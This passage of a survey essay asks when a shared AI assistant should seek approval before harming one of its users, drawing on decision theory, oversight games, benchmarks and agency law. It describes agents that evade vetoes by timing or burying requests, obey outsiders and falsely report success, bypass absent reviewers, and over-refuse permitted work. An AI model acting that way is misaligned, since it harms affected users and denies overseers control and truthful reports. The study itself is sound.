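The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and it does worst when the assistant is confident but wrong. If the assistant believes the chance of a mistake is 1% when it is really 10%, it will expect asking to save only half a point and won't ask. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss from bad handovers that depends on how well calibrated the model's estimates are. Estimates are calibrated if things the model considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

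*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a calibrated gate that decides whether a robot executes, refuses or asks about a spoken or written instruction. The operator sets the losses: 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 2 for asking about an unsafe one, because a person who insists may get the robot to do it anyway. If an instruction is clear with probability *x* and otherwise unsafe, the expected loss is 20(1 − *x*) for executing it, *x* + 2(1 − *x*) for asking and 4*x* for refusing. The robot should therefore execute the instruction if *x* is above 18/19, or about 95%, refuse it if *x* is below 40%, and ask in between.

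Derner fitted the gate on household instructions and tested it with three small language models. It let through none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, one of which only gave the model the costs. In two new robot settings, its loss was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons. I expect conflicts between users to be harder still, because an unsafe instruction breaks a written rule, whereas people can disagree about whether Ana should bear a loss.

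An agent that estimates *p*, the chance of a mistake, also decides in effect whether the limit applies to it, so it is safer for the operator to use the rule when writing the trigger. If *p* is 10% and asking has a cost of 2 points, an approver who catches every mistake is worth asking about losses above 20 points, and one who catches 30% is worth asking only about losses above 67. An operator may also think that Ana is owed a human decision about the school run regardless of the cost, in which case the rule is useful only for lesser interests.

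Review is more worthwhile when an agent's mistakes lead to further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions. In its example, when the expected harm of an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions. When the expected harm is 80% of that cost, the best policy is to review 92%. The model includes no harm from reviewed actions, so it assumes a perfect approver.

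The agent can also look for a way to avoid asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent that lacks something it needs can search for it or ask a human who is not always available. In the worked example, the agent should ask at once if the cost of submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the cost is 8, and after six if it is 60. It should sometimes keep searching while it waits. Ana's assistant could likewise keep trying other slots and withdraw its request if it finds one that suits everybody.

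### The Electric Elves

Waiting for human answers caused problems for scheduling agents long before large language models. In 2000, about ten researchers at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each of them an agent named Friday. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report that an early version learned from its user's answers when to decide for itself and when to ask, but waited indefinitely once it had asked. Colleagues were left waiting in meetings because one user had not told Friday whether he or she would attend.

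The designers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time. It followed its learned rule correctly but ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

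Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a plan for passing control back and forth. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent decides, and D when the agent changes the arrangements to buy time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The failed version was H(5)A, or five minutes for the human and then the agent. A plan such as HDHA asks, postpones the meeting, asks again and only then lets the agent decide. For a plan without postponements, the expected value is

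∫ *P*(*t*)[*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the quality of that decision and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having kept the team waiting. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of 14.8 if the agent decided at once, −277 if it waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back.

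The new version handled nearly 700 meetings in seven months and repeated none of the earlier disasters, although its designers were among its few users. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for changing a meeting in their model, Friday first asked more often and then less. Asking was most useful at intermediate penalties, as in the comparison of acting, asking and refraining, because Friday could safely change the meeting itself when the penalty was low and leave it alone when the penalty was very high.

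If a plan for an override ends in A, the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time, so the plan has to end with the action left undone. Electric Elves had a tool that could enforce this. Users could forbid particular actions or outcomes, and some forbade Friday from moving meetings into lunchtime or from acting without asking in certain situations. The planner also avoided steps that might leave it with only forbidden actions. But each user set these constraints for their own Friday, whereas Ana needs one that binds an assistant she shares with Ben.

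### The Oversight Game

Electric Elves planned its requests from estimates of how people would respond. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, ask whether an agent and a human can learn from experience when to involve the human. They add a control layer to an existing agent without changing the agent itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The existing agent proposes an action, such as giving a guest access to a smart lock.
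2. The control layer chooses to play, which means going ahead, or to ask.
3. At the same time, the human chooses to trust the agent or to oversee it.
4. The two choices together determine what happens.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

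In Overman and Bayati's model, a human who wants to oversee the agent can't stop it if it chooses to "play", meaning to act without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. An approval gate is stricter because the software can block an action even if the agent would not have asked.

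Their main result is that if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation, the human also does at least as well when the agent plays. This requires two conditions. First, the game must have a shared score, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's value is then the shared score plus a remainder that the player's own strategy can't affect. Second, the human's remainder must not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. If the switch leaves the agent no worse off, the shared score has not fallen. The human's remainder has not fallen either, so neither has their sum, which is the human's value.

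The second condition rules out a human who values requests for their own sake, such as a team lead who wants a say in every override. The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The result is then true almost by definition, and it protects only the human in the game. If that human is a team lead who cares about the total, Ana can lose every time without contradicting the theorem.

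Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that are nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per round, switching from asking to playing can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40 points, eight times what Ana would lose from the move.

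In one study's main experiment, researchers trained two language models on simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services. One model acted as the agent and the other played the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. This is good evidence that models can learn when to ask in such tasks, but it isn't evidence about human approvers, because the simulation guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the model playing the human chose to oversee.

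### When the approver does not believe the request

Both players in that game have the same information. But in Ana's team, the assistant may know about the school run when the team lead does not, and the lead may know how much the deadline matters. Tong (2026) gives each side private knowledge of this kind in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to give way, so the grab would be worth −840 points to the operator, compared with +430 on a sound shelf. The operator can't see the sensor readings and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab appears to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 points. An operator who doesn't treat the robot's request as evidence of danger will let the grab go ahead. The robot can predict this,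 so it has no reason to accept the 100-point penalty for asking, and the stack falls.

The operator would intervene only if the chance of a hazard were above 430/1,270, or about 34%. But if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator knows to stop the grab whenever the robot asks. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the robot thinks there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would mind the damage. Tong calls the cases where these two outcomes differ a "slab" of avoidable harm. In the simple rule, *q* is zero for these cases, even though the operator is attentive and wants to avoid accidents.

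The operator can learn over repeated rounds to take requests seriously, either by seeing stacks fall or by noticing when the robot asks. If her team lead had to learn from bad outcomes, Ana would miss several pick-ups first. Tong recommends making requests credible from the start, for instance by keeping them rare enough to be informative. Tong's robot can only ask or not ask, but a scheduling assistant can also write that Ana collects her son at that hour. The model also gives the robot and the operator the same payoff, so it doesn't cover an approver who understands the harm but would rather have the new slot.

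### Why an agent would accept a veto

So far the designer has decided when the agent should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers whether an agent that pursues a goal would have its own reason to let a human stop it. The robot in the paper can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance first determines how good the action is and only the human finds out.

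Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting beats the better alternative by the smaller of the expected harm that the human prevents and the expected benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off. In the earlier notation these are *pL* and (1 − *p*)*G*, assuming that the approver makes no mistakes and that asking has no downside.

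The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human's answers had nothing to do with the action's value, asking would amount to choosing at random between acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. If the robot is certain what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that should not give a toddler an off switch on the way to preschool.

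The game also has only one human, who knows their own interests and acts on them. If that human is Ben and he is perfectly rational, he will approve the new slot because it is good for him. The theorem therefore gives the assistant a reason to defer to Ben but no reason to protect Ana.

### An agent that is sure of its goal

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent without this uncertainty. Clark calls an agent settled if it expects a human veto neither to teach it anything about its goal nor to catch its mistakes in pursuing it. Such an agent expects only a loss from a veto. If humans veto its plans with probability *v* and it loses *L* from each veto, it expects to lose *vL* and would gain by making vetoes less likely.

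Clark argues that a goal of promoting human welfare would remove only part of this incentive. An agent with that goal has no reason to get rid of the people whose welfare it promotes, but it may have reason to make itself indispensable or to influence the few people who hold the veto. Those people sometimes use the veto for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability or political pressure, so the agent can expect that obeying them will sometimes hinder its goal.

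Harm to the people who hold a veto may do little to deter an agent from getting around them. If ten people can veto an agent that serves a million, and its goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, then wiping out all ten people's welfare would reduce the total by only one part in 100,000. A scheduling assistant that had already settled on a plan could do something far less drastic, such as sending its requests when the team lead is busiest or leaving the school run to the last line.

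This applies to the approver the same reasoning that lets four colleagues' convenience outweigh Ana's loss. Clark accepts that the reasoning fails if the goal treats people's autonomy as a side constraint, because manipulating even one overseer would then violate the goal. It also fails if everyone loses when an agent escapes accountable oversight, because that loss grows with the population. A limit on what the agent may do to any one person could therefore protect approvers as well as affected users, if the agent's own goal includes that limit.

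Clark's argument also assumes that the agent's goal adds up welfare across people, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that the agent gains more than it loses by influencing them. When vetoes are already rare, the agent may not gain enough, in which case it does best to comply. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested whether real systems are settled about their own competence.

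The incentive can reverse if an agent expects approvers to catch its mistakes, because it then has a reason to keep them able to say no. That expectation is reasonable only if approvers do catch mistakes. A low *q* therefore gives the operator less reason to ask and the agent less reason to accept the answer.

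## Whether current models notice conflicts and ask

In these models and calculations, the agent already knows that its action might be wrong and only has to decide what to do. Ana's assistant has to notice that the new slot would hurt her before it can choose to ask. It can fail at either step, and each failure needs a different remedy. If the assistant doesn't notice the conflict, the operator can give it more information about Ana or write a trigger that doesn't rely on its judgement. If it notices the school run and moves the meeting anyway, more information won't help, and the operator needs different instructions or training, or software that blocks the move.

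### Conflicts with a correct answer

Yang and colleagues used a benchmark called Muses-Bench to measure how well models serve several people at once. They first published it in April 2026 and later added newer models, bringing the total to 26. The benchmark has three tasks, all with simulated users.

In the first task, several employees send the model instructions, each with an authority level from 1 to 10. For example, a chief executive might want to stop work on a product while an engineer wants to continue it and blog about it. The model has to list the instructions it accepts and carry them out. Nearly every model was less accurate when the instructions conflicted than when they were compatible. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

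The conflict may explain only part of the drop in accuracy. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave four models only a top-ranked user's request from each conflicting case. Accuracy should have risen if conflict caused the whole drop. It rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so for some models the conflicting cases may just have contained harder instructions.

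In the second task, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, over ten rounds of conversation. Some users are entitled to the information, and others try to get it through pressure or false claims of permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on answering entitled users. A model could also become less reliable at enforcing a limit that protects Ana if Ben keeps asking, although the task concerns secrets, not losses.

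In the third task, scheduling a meeting, even the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded only 80.1% of the time. It succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when they revealed some of it only on request. Yang and colleagues reran the task on four models with a single organiser who answered for everyone from the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, so much of the difficulty is in keeping track of several people rather than finding a slot. One older model, Llama-3-70B, announced that everyone agreed although a participant had reported a clash.

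All three tasks test whether a model follows fixed rules about authority, confidentiality and availability, so a model can score perfectly without recognising that a decision is unfair to one of several users with equal standing. The benchmark also gives no credit for handing the decision to a human. It shows that models sometimes miss conflicts that users have stated explicitly, so they are unlikely to reliably notice conflicts that nobody has mentioned.

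### Someone outside the conversation

When Ben asks for a new time, Ana isn't there to object. Li and Shi tested whether agents protect a person who is not in the conversation, in scenarios where an agent deals with a third party for its principal. An agent failed if it gave away the principal's secrets, gave in to pressure, or refused the principal's own reasonable requests.

Nine of the 13 models failed in about 20% of runs or fewer. Three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, almost always by refusing too much, and one fell in between. Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven loyalty rules and also trained smaller models to copy an agent that had such a prompt. With both methods, agents that leaked less also refused more. For Ana's team, the equivalent would be an assistant that protects her by refusing to move any meetings.

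The low failure rates are encouraging, but the agent's instructions often list what it must protect, so the agent doesn't have to notice the conflict on its own. The tested models, which include GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, are also from an earlier generation.

Newer models did much worse when nobody pointed out the conflict. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, for example changing a user's password to one the user had picked. They then added a message from somebody else that contradicted the user, such as an email from a contact proposing a different password. The sender had no authority over the task, so the agent should have kept to the user's instructions.

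On average, this one message made the models fail 42.2% of the tasks they had passed without it. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6% to 45.6%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 90.8% to 66.7%. Pass rates tended to fall further for more capable models. Agents complied about as often when the message affected money or passwords as when it affected something easy to reverse, and the sender's identity made little difference. In about half of the runs in which the agent read the message, it did what the sender wanted and told the user the task had succeeded. It rarely stopped to say it couldn't finish.

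These runs don't cleanly separate failing to notice from failing to ask, because an agent could have noticed the contradiction and privately decided that the contact had a point, though the result for the user was the same. The scenario also differs from Ana's because Ben is a legitimate user of the assistant and the contact is not. But if an agent lets an outsider overrule its user, it will probably let one user overrule another, particularly when the overruled user hasn't said anything.

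### When the reviewer does not answer

An agent can also know that a decision belongs to someone else and still bypass them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) placed two agents with separate tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could edit its own files but had to send changes to the other's files through a reviewer. After two tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. The agent that owned a file could still make the change as a favour. Its permissions allowed this, but the intended workflow did not. Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they gained nothing by doing so.

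They did favours anyway, in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark and 95% of runs on a second one based on real software projects. In some tasks on the first benchmark, the obvious change would break something for an absent team, although a safe alternative existed. In these tasks, 43.7% of the favours harmed that team.

The four models, all from late 2026, differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours in about 29% of tasks on the first benchmark, but at most 1.4% of the favours that could have harmed the absent team did so. GPT-6 Luna did favours in about 70% of tasks and caused harm far more often. All four models rarely refused explicitly. An agent can therefore avoid harming outsiders without respecting the reviewer's role, so an operator who wants both has to test for both.

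Much of the harm seems to come from agents not noticing it, since they didn't normally learn what happened to the absent team. When Choudhury and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna afterwards which edits had broken that team's tests, the harmful share of its favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%. However, it did favours slightly more often and was no more inclined to wait for the reviewer.

A workflow rule worked better when it applied to the agent that could do the favour. Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer still left favours in 61% of tasks, down from 86%, because the other agent saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required reduced favours to zero. The blocked agent then couldn't finish its task. Ben's request should likewise remain blocked while the approver is on holiday. However, these agents were helping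 other agents, and an assistant might treat a human colleague's request differently.

### Asking for a missing fact

Most research on whether agents ask questions is about missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed, made vague or contradicted. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without a definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about these facts.

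The four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The researchers attributed the gap to poor judgement about when to ask, since the models had the skill to do most of the tasks and a tool for asking.

They scored this judgement with a measure called ASK-F1. Let *P* be the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *R* the share of the gaps that it asks about. Then

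ASK-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The score is high only if both shares are high. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking fifty questions, only four of which are relevant. Its *R* is 80% but its *P* is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The models averaged 40.5% on database tasks and 37.4% on programming tasks.

The models failed for different reasons. The GPT models rarely realised that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model can notice a problem and still not ask about it.

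Whether the model noticed a gap also depended on what it could inspect. On the database tasks, Opus asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. Ana's assistant is similarly limited if it reads only Ben's message, which doesn't mention a school run.

Training can improve both abilities. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the problems. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had apparently learned something general about recognising what it didn't know. In both kinds of task, however, a fact is either missing or present, whereas whether Ana's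 loss is too large is partly a matter of opinion.

Newer models have replaced all four of the original ones, and the newest do far better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 solved 79.7% of the tasks when it had to decide whether to ask, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%. Newer models don't account for the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, compared with 24% in the original paper. Even so, the conclusion that no leading model can correctly decide when to ask for a missing fact is out of date.

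The software around the model matters too. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding agents and tried to make them ask more questions. The best instructions raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% in OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded strongly to being told that it must ask, while Claude Code responded more when the instructions no longer let it skip a question because it thought the existing code implied the answer. These products now use newer models, but an operator still can't assume that an instruction that works in one agent will work in another.

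### Asking for permission

Ana's assistant may have all the facts about the school run and still need approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for permission from asking for missing facts. In its 156 short scenarios, the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The ten models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

All ten models asked less often when they had to do a task with tools than when they only had to judge a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question to the user. The comparison doesn't explain the drop, because the two versions differed in several ways. With tools, for example, the model had to come up with the action itself, and the instructions never mentioned permission. Still, the drop is a good reason not to evaluate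 an assistant by describing Ana's case and asking what it would do.

Pochampally also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, while making the result visible to other people made almost no difference for most models. This is weak evidence about conflicts between users, because an action that others can see doesn't necessarily harm them, and each feature appeared in only three families of scenarios. But it suggests that models' caution may depend more on whether an action can be undone than on whom it affects. If so, a model might move a meeting without asking, even when the move harms one of its users, because the meeting can be moved back.

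Clear rules helped a lot. Three of the models received a written policy that determined when to ask, and they made the right choice 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. This is the best evidence in these studies for a written trigger, such as the rule about hours marked as private. However, the scenarios supplied the facts that the policy depended on. If Ana's calendar shows only a grey block, the assistant can't tell that the hour is private, so it can follow the rule and still move the meeting without asking.

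### Different models, different thresholds

Without a rule like this, each model applies its own threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a human. Under the cost rule, if a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

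The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then estimated the model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it usually acted even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Two models had estimated thresholds above 100%, meaning they would escalate more often than not even if they were sure to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

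The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition examined. These faults can offset each other. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident about its predictions but still escalated readily. An operator who looks only at how often an assistant asks could easily mistake offsetting faults for good judgement.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' decisions for the case in which a mistake costs four times as much as escalating:

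| Model | No intervention | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

The figures are the share of decisions that were right given those costs. For Qwen, neither remedy helped much by itself. Training on worked examples of the calculation worked best. Qwen then made almost perfect decisions at six different cost ratios, including on film preferences, which had not been part of its training. But the prompt gave Qwen its chance of being right. Without that number, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Nobody will give Ana's assistant a reliable figure for the chance that a move is wrong.

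All eight models are out of date, so their thresholds are weak evidence of where current models' thresholds lie. Operators would still be wise to remeasure the threshold whenever they change models, since even two models from the same family and generation differed by 38 points.

### The test that is missing

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also come closest to measuring what Ana needs. In a side experiment, they gave six of the models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The models escalated 68% to 100% of the time. This looks reassuring because every choice in these dilemmas harms some people to spare others.

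There are other explanations for this caution. The models had to predict what a person would choose and were right only about 40% to 71% of the time, which was a good reason to escalate even if the conflict between people had no effect on their decisions. The prompt also offered escalation as one of two options, and Pochampally's results suggest that models ask less when they have to act. Finally, the moral problem is easier to notice in a choice between two elderly pedestrians and three passengers than in a change to a weekly meeting, which looks like routine administration.

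None of these studies directly tests whether an agent asks a human before imposing a loss on one of its users to benefit the others. Yang and colleagues study conflicts among several users but give no credit for escalating. Pochampally gives credit for asking permission, but the agent is carrying out a single user's instructions and asks that same user.

An operator could build a small version of the missing test from Ana's case. The assistant would receive Ben's request many times, with real tools and a copy of the team's calendars. The new slot would clash with Ana's school run in half of the trials and with nothing in the other half. The operator would record whether the assistant looked at Ana's calendar, whether its reasoning or messages mentioned her loss, and whether it asked before moving the meeting. If it never mentions the loss, it probably didn't notice the conflict, although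 models don't always write down what influences them. If it mentions the loss but moves the meeting without asking, it noticed the conflict and failed to ask. The trials without a clash are needed because an assistant that asks about every meeting would otherwise get a perfect score.

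## Who is entitled to approve

An assistant could pass such a test by asking Ben. He made the request, he can answer within seconds, and he will probably say yes, because he gains 3 points from the new slot and loses nothing. An operator therefore has to decide whose approval counts, as well as when the assistant must ask for it.

### The person at the keyboard

Approval prompts come from software built for one user. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. One reporter's Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). Asking the user still made sense as a design, because the reporter was paying for the eggs and could judge whether they were worth the price.

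With the same design, a shared assistant would show Ben a message such as "Move the weekly meeting to three o'clock?" His click would confirm that the assistant understood him, but it wouldn't show that Ana accepts the loss, and Ben has no power to accept it for her.

Adding the school run to the message may not be enough to make Ben refuse. If he thinks only about himself and Ana, he will refuse only if he gives her 5-point loss more than 60% of the weight he gives his own 3-point gain. If he also thinks about the three colleagues who would benefit, their gains add 9 points in favour of the move, and he may approve it out of public spirit. It is still worth asking him whether he wants to go ahead, because he may drop the request when he learns how it would affect Ana, and then the assistant needn't bother anyone else.

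### Four possible approvers

Besides Ben, the assistant could seek approval from Ana, from the operator (here through the team lead), or from an arbiter outside the team. Each one's approval means something different.

| Approver | What a yes means | What they know best | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, the requesting user | An instruction: he still wants the move | Why he asked and how urgent it is | Gains 3 points |
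| Ana, the affected user | Consent: she accepts the loss | The school run, and whether her mother can help | Loses 5 points |
| The operator, through the team lead | An exercise of authority: the organisation imposes the loss and answers for it | The deadline and the rules on working hours | Usually benefits when the total rises |
| An independent arbiter | A ruling: the reasons for the move justify the loss | Only what the others explain | Ideally nothing |

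Ana's consent is the only one of the four that changes what is being done to her. If she agrees freely and knows what she is agreeing to, nobody is imposing anything on her, as with Nozick's boxer. Her refusal is less informative, because everyone already knew she would rather not lose 5 points, and it is little evidence of whether her colleagues' reasons are good enough.

The team lead's approval gives Ana someone to complain to, but it doesn't make the loss more acceptable to her. A lead can usually set meeting times within working hours, and may know about a deadline that nobody else has mentioned. The lead may also be one of the four people who would gain 3 points. This conflict of interest is worse on a delivery platform, because the operator earns money from the five customers whose food arrives sooner, and an employee who approves the detour is deciding in the employer's favour.

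An arbiter has no such stake but is slow and knows least about the case. Sometimes there is no alternative. *MPAC* points out that when people are independent of one another, no one has the authority to decide for all of them. They have to agree, follow a policy they accepted earlier, or go to an arbiter they all recognise. Most flatmates and two companies that share a booking agent are in this position.

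For Ana's team, a sensible order is for the agent to check that Ben still wants the move and then ask Ana, since Ben's approval should never be enough by itself. The agent should go to someone else only if Ana refuses or can't answer. That person should be the team lead, or a manager from another team if the lead stands to gain from the new slot.

### Serving two people whose interests conflict

Lawyers, brokers and other human agents faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, lists a duty to act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent represents. An agent may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, or use the principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. Several people can also act as "coprincipals"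 and appoint the same agent, which is roughly how Ana's team uses its assistant.

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties. For the consent to be valid, the human agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose all the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, including facts the agent should have known. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of their relationship. Someone who acts for several principals in a transaction between them owes good faith, fair dealing and disclosure to each one.

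The rules for lawyers are stricter. Under ABA's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, the American Bar Association's model for state rules, a lawyer may act despite a conflict between current clients only if four conditions hold:

1. The lawyer reasonably believes that he or she can represent each affected client competently and diligently.
2. No law prohibits the representation.
3. The clients are not making claims against each other in the same proceedings.
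4. Each affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Under the fourth condition, the client who benefits can't consent for the one who loses. The first three mean that consent can't cure every conflict. The comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, the state's version of the rule, mention that some states forbid one lawyer to represent several defendants in a capital case, even if all of them agree. A lawyer may not even ask for consent to a conflict of this kind. An AI agent's operator could treat some overrides the same way, such as delaying one patient's urgent treatment to shorten everyone else's wait. The software should block such an action rather than send it to an approver.

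The Kansas comments also cover consent given in advance, which matters because operators will be tempted to get everyone's approval once, in the terms of use. Open-ended consent to future conflicts is ordinarily ineffective because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks, while consent to a particular type of conflict the client already knows about is ordinarily effective. By this standard, a clause that allows "changes in the interest of the team" does not bind Ana, but she could agree in advance to let the assistant move the weekly meeting anywhere between ten and two with a day's notice.

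These standards may be too demanding for managing a calendar. Klingler argues that the rule fits transactional work badly, and that lawyers who do such work have less need for a ban on conflicts. The comments let a lawyer act for clients who broadly want the same thing, such as the founders of a business, and they don't require disclosure and consent merely because harm is possible later. Ana and Ben are more like two founders than two litigants. The legal precedent is therefore a good reason to ask Ana about the school run, but not about every shortened lunch.

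It also assumes that Ana is one of the assistant's principals. Her employer could say that the assistant works for the company, so any duty of loyalty it had would be to the company. Lawyers face this difficulty with estates, where the client may be the executor in one state and the estate with its beneficiaries in another. The Kansas comments advise lawyers to make their role clear to everyone involved. Ana should at least know whether the assistant is supposed to act in her interests.

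### Duties of loyalty for AI agents

None of these duties applies directly to an AI agent. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain that the law treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. They also doubt that the common law would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind the software, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to create such a duty for developers and deployers, starting in regulated sectors such as health care and finance.

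Under their proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and stop the agent from steering users towards the company's own products in ways that materially harm them. They could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because users may lack the time or skill to assess a conflict and can't see the options that the agent rejected.

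In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) suggests similar duties of disclosure and confidentiality. He also raises the possibility of presuming that an AI agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions promote the user's interests. Ana's assistant could never pass that test for an override, which by definition harms her for the sake of others. At best, it could show that someone entitled to approve the harm had approved it.

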